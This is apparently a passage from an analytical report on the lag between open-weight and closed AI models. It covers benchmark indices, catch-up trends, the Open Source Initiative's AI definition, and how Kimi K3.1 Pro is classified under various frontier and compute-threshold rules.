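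The peak from which the gap narrowed is also doubtful. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which used the same index in June, puts the widest gap at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. On that index, the first closed model to reach DeepSeek-V3's score was Claude 3 Opus, released about ten months earlier. In Epoch AI's scores from October 2025, the first was o1-mini, released only 105 days before DeepSeek-V3. The Intelligence Index uses tests hard enough for the models of 2026, and according to the chart's notes, the order of models from 2023 is noisy because they all score so low. If the same problem affected models from 2024, the 9.8-month gap was exaggerated and some of the later narrowing was not real.

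### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, make the strongest case that it is. They argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history of language models, because tests become too easy. They therefore divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and choose about four benchmarks for each. For each era, they measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began it.

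The first era started with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had an average score of 75.7, while Llama 2 70B scored only 39.9. Open-weight models did not close that gap until July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. Closing the gap took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

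The trend is based on only three eras, and the size of the latest fall in catch-up time depends on which model marks the start of the third. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts found it unusually reliable as an agent, but GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored higher on their benchmarks. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the previous era, rather than by almost half as it did with Opus 4.5. The benchmarks for the agent era also lean towards software and computer use, where Dborin found the fastest improvement.

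Mozilla's figures also suggest that open-weight models are catching up. In its fit to METR's data, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At the closed models' pace, a lag of 4.4 months is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings, so closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, open-weight models would close the gap by about 0.075 doublings a month and catch up in roughly 11 months, around August 2027. This forecast deserves the same caution as Dborin's, because it extends two fitted trends well beyond the data and Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction.

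In mid-2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by less than the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It cautioned that this result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Barry's October estimate of six to seven months could mean that the gap has widened again since those jumps, but the difference could also come from using different tests.

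Other results show no narrowing. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has since grown on both the public and the private tests. The flagships that Raschka lists show no trend either, with lags at release of 71, 130, 95 and 175 days, in chronological order. The evidence supports a narrowing in coding, but not in all areas.

A constant lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. thezvi wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open-weight models had been, "but the months are denser now". On the ECI, a four-month lag meant a gap of about 2 points at the frontier's pace before reasoning models, and means a gap of almost 5 points at its recent pace. Both the gap in points and the lag in months therefore matter when judging whether open-weight models are becoming better substitutes for closed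 ones.

### What the Open Source Initiative's definition requires

All these estimates concern models whose weights anyone can download. The Open Source Initiative asks for much more before it calls an AI system open source. Under version 1.0 of its definition, a developer must publish three things under suitable terms:

- the parameters, including the weights
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
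- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The developer must describe all of the data, including anything it cannot share, but does not have to publish the data itself. It must explain where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it. The same requirements apply to anyone who calls only a model or its weights "open source".

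Mozilla found that all sixteen releases it examined lacked this information about the data. It prints ten criteria beside the result and labels them as the initiative's definition, but they are the initiative's criteria for ordinary software, which cover matters such as redistribution and discrimination between users. None of them mentions training data, so the result makes sense only under the separate definition for AI.

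The difference between the two sets of criteria also explains why a model can have an approved open-source licence and still not be open source AI. The Open Source Initiative notes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, a response to Mozilla, that half of the ten most-used models in the report have licences it has approved, but that this does not mean they meet its AI definition. A licence sets out what people may do with the files they receive, so a model can have an approved one even if its developer never published a description of the data.

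Taken literally, the "open-source frontier" would exclude all sixteen releases. It would consist of models like the one, also described by Mozilla, that a public consortium in Switzerland trained and released with its weights, data and training code. None of the estimates above measures how far such models trail closed ones, but the lag is almost certainly longer than those estimates.

Anyone can still test an open-weight model without this information, but the results are harder to interpret. With a full account of the training data, outsiders could check whether it included a benchmark's questions, and then estimate how much of the difference between the public and private lags comes from leaked questions. At present, they can only infer this from the scores.

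## Kimi K3.1 Pro under each definition

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December, its lag had grown by 29 days and its distance from the leader on a widely used index had quadrupled, although the model had not changed.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares the two models on tests run by Artificial Analysis. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes coding and other tasks by typing commands, the score rose from 13% to 67%, the highest Artificial Analysis had measured for any model. On the physics test CritPt, the score rose only from 23% to 25%.

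### Twelve days without weights

Between 23 October and 4 November, people could use the model only through Moonshot's apps and paid service, so it wasn't yet part of the open-source frontier. On the day of release, the programmer Simon Willison described it as "not yet open weights" (Willison, 2026, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Franzen expected it to take the open-weight lead once Moonshot published the weights.

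Artificial Analysis was less consistent. In October, it labelled the model a "Proprietary model" on its page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But in an article four days after the release, it called the model the top open-weight model, while noting that the weights were not out yet. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had similarly compared Kimi K3 with its "open weights peers" ten days before the weights were due.

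On the index of 27 October, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader if Kimi K3.1 Pro counted as open-weight and 26 points behind if it didn't. Artificial Analysis gave both figures.

Mozilla's September chart of the ten highest-scoring models has a separate category for such models, "Weights promised, not shipped", alongside open weights and closed models.

One can reasonably argue that a promised model should count as open. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on the date it had promised, and it seems to have done the same with Kimi K3, whose weights it had promised for 27 July. Raschka's 95-day lag for Kimi K3 matches the time between 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and 27 July. A company choosing a model in October for the following year could sensibly have included Kimi K3.1 Pro among its downloadable options.

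A developer that has promised to release a model's weights can still miss its date, attach a stricter licence or alter the model first. Until the weights are out, outsiders can't inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted of Kimi K3. Mozilla's category is the best solution because it records the promise without counting it as a release. If a chart has only two categories, "closed" is accurate until the weights are released.

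### Why the lag grew from 64 to 93 days

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on the Progress Index and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. Raschka found that the first publicly available closed model to reach 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Every figure for Kimi's lag counts from that day:

| Counted to | Event | Days since 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot releases the model | 52 |
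| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights | 64 |
| 3 December | Raschka publishes the comparison | 93 |

The start date is fixed, so the lag grows by one day every day, and a lag of 64 days becomes 93 days after another 29. Someone who accepted the promise to release the weights and counted to 23 October would get 52 days.

The gap in points changes only when a score changes or a new leader appears. Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November set the gap at 31 points but did not affect the lag. Kimi would have been 93 days behind on 3 December even if Anthropic had released nothing since September.

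As with Llama 3.1 405B, a slightly different score could have changed the lag a lot. If Kimi had scored 14 points lower, tying Amazon's Ergo, its lag at release would have been 148 days instead of 64.

Like the ECI, the Progress Index chart in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses each model's highest-scoring effort setting, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably more than 93 days behind when run at the lowest of its three settings.

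### A new index for the same models

Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index with version 5 on 27 October, four days after Kimi's release. The table shows how four models scored on each version.

| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

Kimi went from 2 points ahead of Astra to 11 behind, and its gap with Opus 5.5 grew from 3 points to 12. This happened because the tests and their weights changed, not the models. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were scored on the same version, 4.3, so the 11-point rise from 44 to 55 does reflect a better model.

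The gap can also change when the index and the models stay the same. Moonshot shrank the gap for downloadable models from 26 points to 12 just by publishing Kimi's weights.

Artificial Analysis had been moving towards private tests for weeks. On 4 September, it announced version 4.2, which gave more weight to questions or answers that developers can't see, "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 raised the share of private material from 40% to 45%, according to a company post archived by the newsletter The Code. In version 5, the share is 60%.

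Artificial Analysis acknowledged that open-weight models "fall further behind in v5". It reported the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private, so private questions alone don't explain the change, although open-weight models generally do worse on them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists each test's weight. Multiplying that weight by the difference in scores gives an estimate of how much the test adds to Kimi's 12-point deficit.

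| Test | Private | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 at least |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

Kimi's figure for FrontierCode is an upper limit because Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the best open-weight model on that test, with 28%. The four tests account for about 11 points of the 12-point gap, and the other five add little on balance. The two public tests contribute 6.85 points, more than half of the gap.

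Much of the widening seems to come from what the new index tests, not from its secrecy. The index now includes Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks on which Kimi is weak. Moonshot's own figures show almost the same deficit, with Kimi at 38.1% and Opus 5.5 at 63.3%. Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which Kimi was only 20 Elo points behind Opus.

HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Opus led Kimi by 61% to 52% on the original and leads by 68% to 37% on the refined version. Half of the new questions test knowledge, which is harder for the leading models than reasoning, so Kimi's knowledge may be weaker. Kimi may also have done unusually well on questions that the refined version leaves out. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

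### A lower hacking score by choice

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the effect on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
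| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved Kimi K3.1 Pro to second place at exploiting flaws, behind DeepSeek's open-weight model, which it would otherwise have beaten. The released model is still far better at this than Kimi K3, because the cuts undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

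A developer can thus lower a model's place on one scale without making it much weaker overall. None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index is a hacking test, so reducing a model's hacking ability might not affect its general score. Kimi K3.1 Pro also remained ahead of DeepSeek, by 64% to 57%, on the Cyber Index, which measures how well models find and fix vulnerabilities (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Which of the two models leads on cybersecurity therefore depends on whether the test measures attack or defence.

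Under a rule based on dangerous skills, a lower score is good if the model is really less able to do harm. Removing hacking material from the training data is better for this than teaching the model to refuse, because a model that refuses may still have the skill. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on that material, so altered copies could score higher than the 81% scored by the version Moonshot published.

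### The verdicts

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a frontier model under the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month rule. No closed model had reached 337 points on the Progress Index before 1 September 2026, so Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every model that had been in wide use for a year by December. It will lose the label around 1 September 2027, when Fable 5.1 has been out for a year. Other benchmarks could give a different date.

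It is uncertain whether Kimi K3.1 Pro meets the compute-based definitions. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. The standard estimate is six operations per active weight for each training token, or about 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Pretraining would therefore reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and the Californian and New York threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at about 160 trillion.

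Moonshot does not appear to have published the number of tokens it used to pretrain Kimi K3.1 Pro. It trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, and the same number for K3.1 Pro would give 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The later reinforcement learning also counts, and Moonshot describes it as substantial, so the total is probably above the threshold. Unless Moonshot used far more data than it did for K2, the total would reach 10²⁶ only if the later training used more than nine times as much compute as pretraining. A total that high seems unlikely, but nobody outside Moonshot can rule it out.

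Epoch AI does not appear to have published an ECI score for the model either. Fable 5.1, which Kimi matched on the Progress Index, scored 166 on the ECI in October, three points behind the leaders. If Kimi matched it on the ECI too, it would have met a ten-point rule then. But the models have different strengths. Fable 5.1 scored 60% on HLE-Diamond, 23 percentage points more than Kimi, so their equal Progress Index scores are weak evidence that their ECI scores would also be equal.

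Kimi K3.1 Pro has been the best open-weight model since 4 November, and on 3 December it was 14 points ahead of Ergo. It is open-weight rather than open-source because its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence specific to the model, not a standard open-source one.

Some researchers choose their panels as if "closed" and "frontier" meant the same thing. Sorting models by access alone would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro in the frontier group in October and taken it out in November. A panel based on well-known American brands, like the one in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, would have left it out in both months.

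| Rule | 23 October to 3 November | 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month rule, on the Progress Index | Frontier | Frontier, until about September 2027 |
| EU threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP | Unknown, probably above | Unknown, probably above |
| California and New York threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP | Unknown, probably below | Unknown, probably below |
| Within ten ECI points of the leader | Unknown | Unknown |
| Best open-weight model | No | Yes |
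| Closed models count as frontier | Frontier | Not frontier |

The last two rows conflict most directly, because publishing the weights made the model qualify under one definition and disqualified it under the other. Moonshot could have kept the model in a "frontier" group limited to closed models by breaking its promise to publish the weights. A panel using that group would now exclude Kimi K3.1 Pro but include the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5.

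The twelve-month rule and the closed panel classify the model differently on 3 December because the rule is based only on performance and the panel only on access. The compute laws may also classify it differently because their thresholds differ. Total compute between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would bring the model under the EU's presumption but not under California's definition.

Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as "trailing frontier" depends on whether the gap is measured in time or in Intelligence Index points. It is 93 days behind, so it fits a rule of one to six months and will until 1 March 2027. Under a ten-point limit, it would have lost the label on 27 October.
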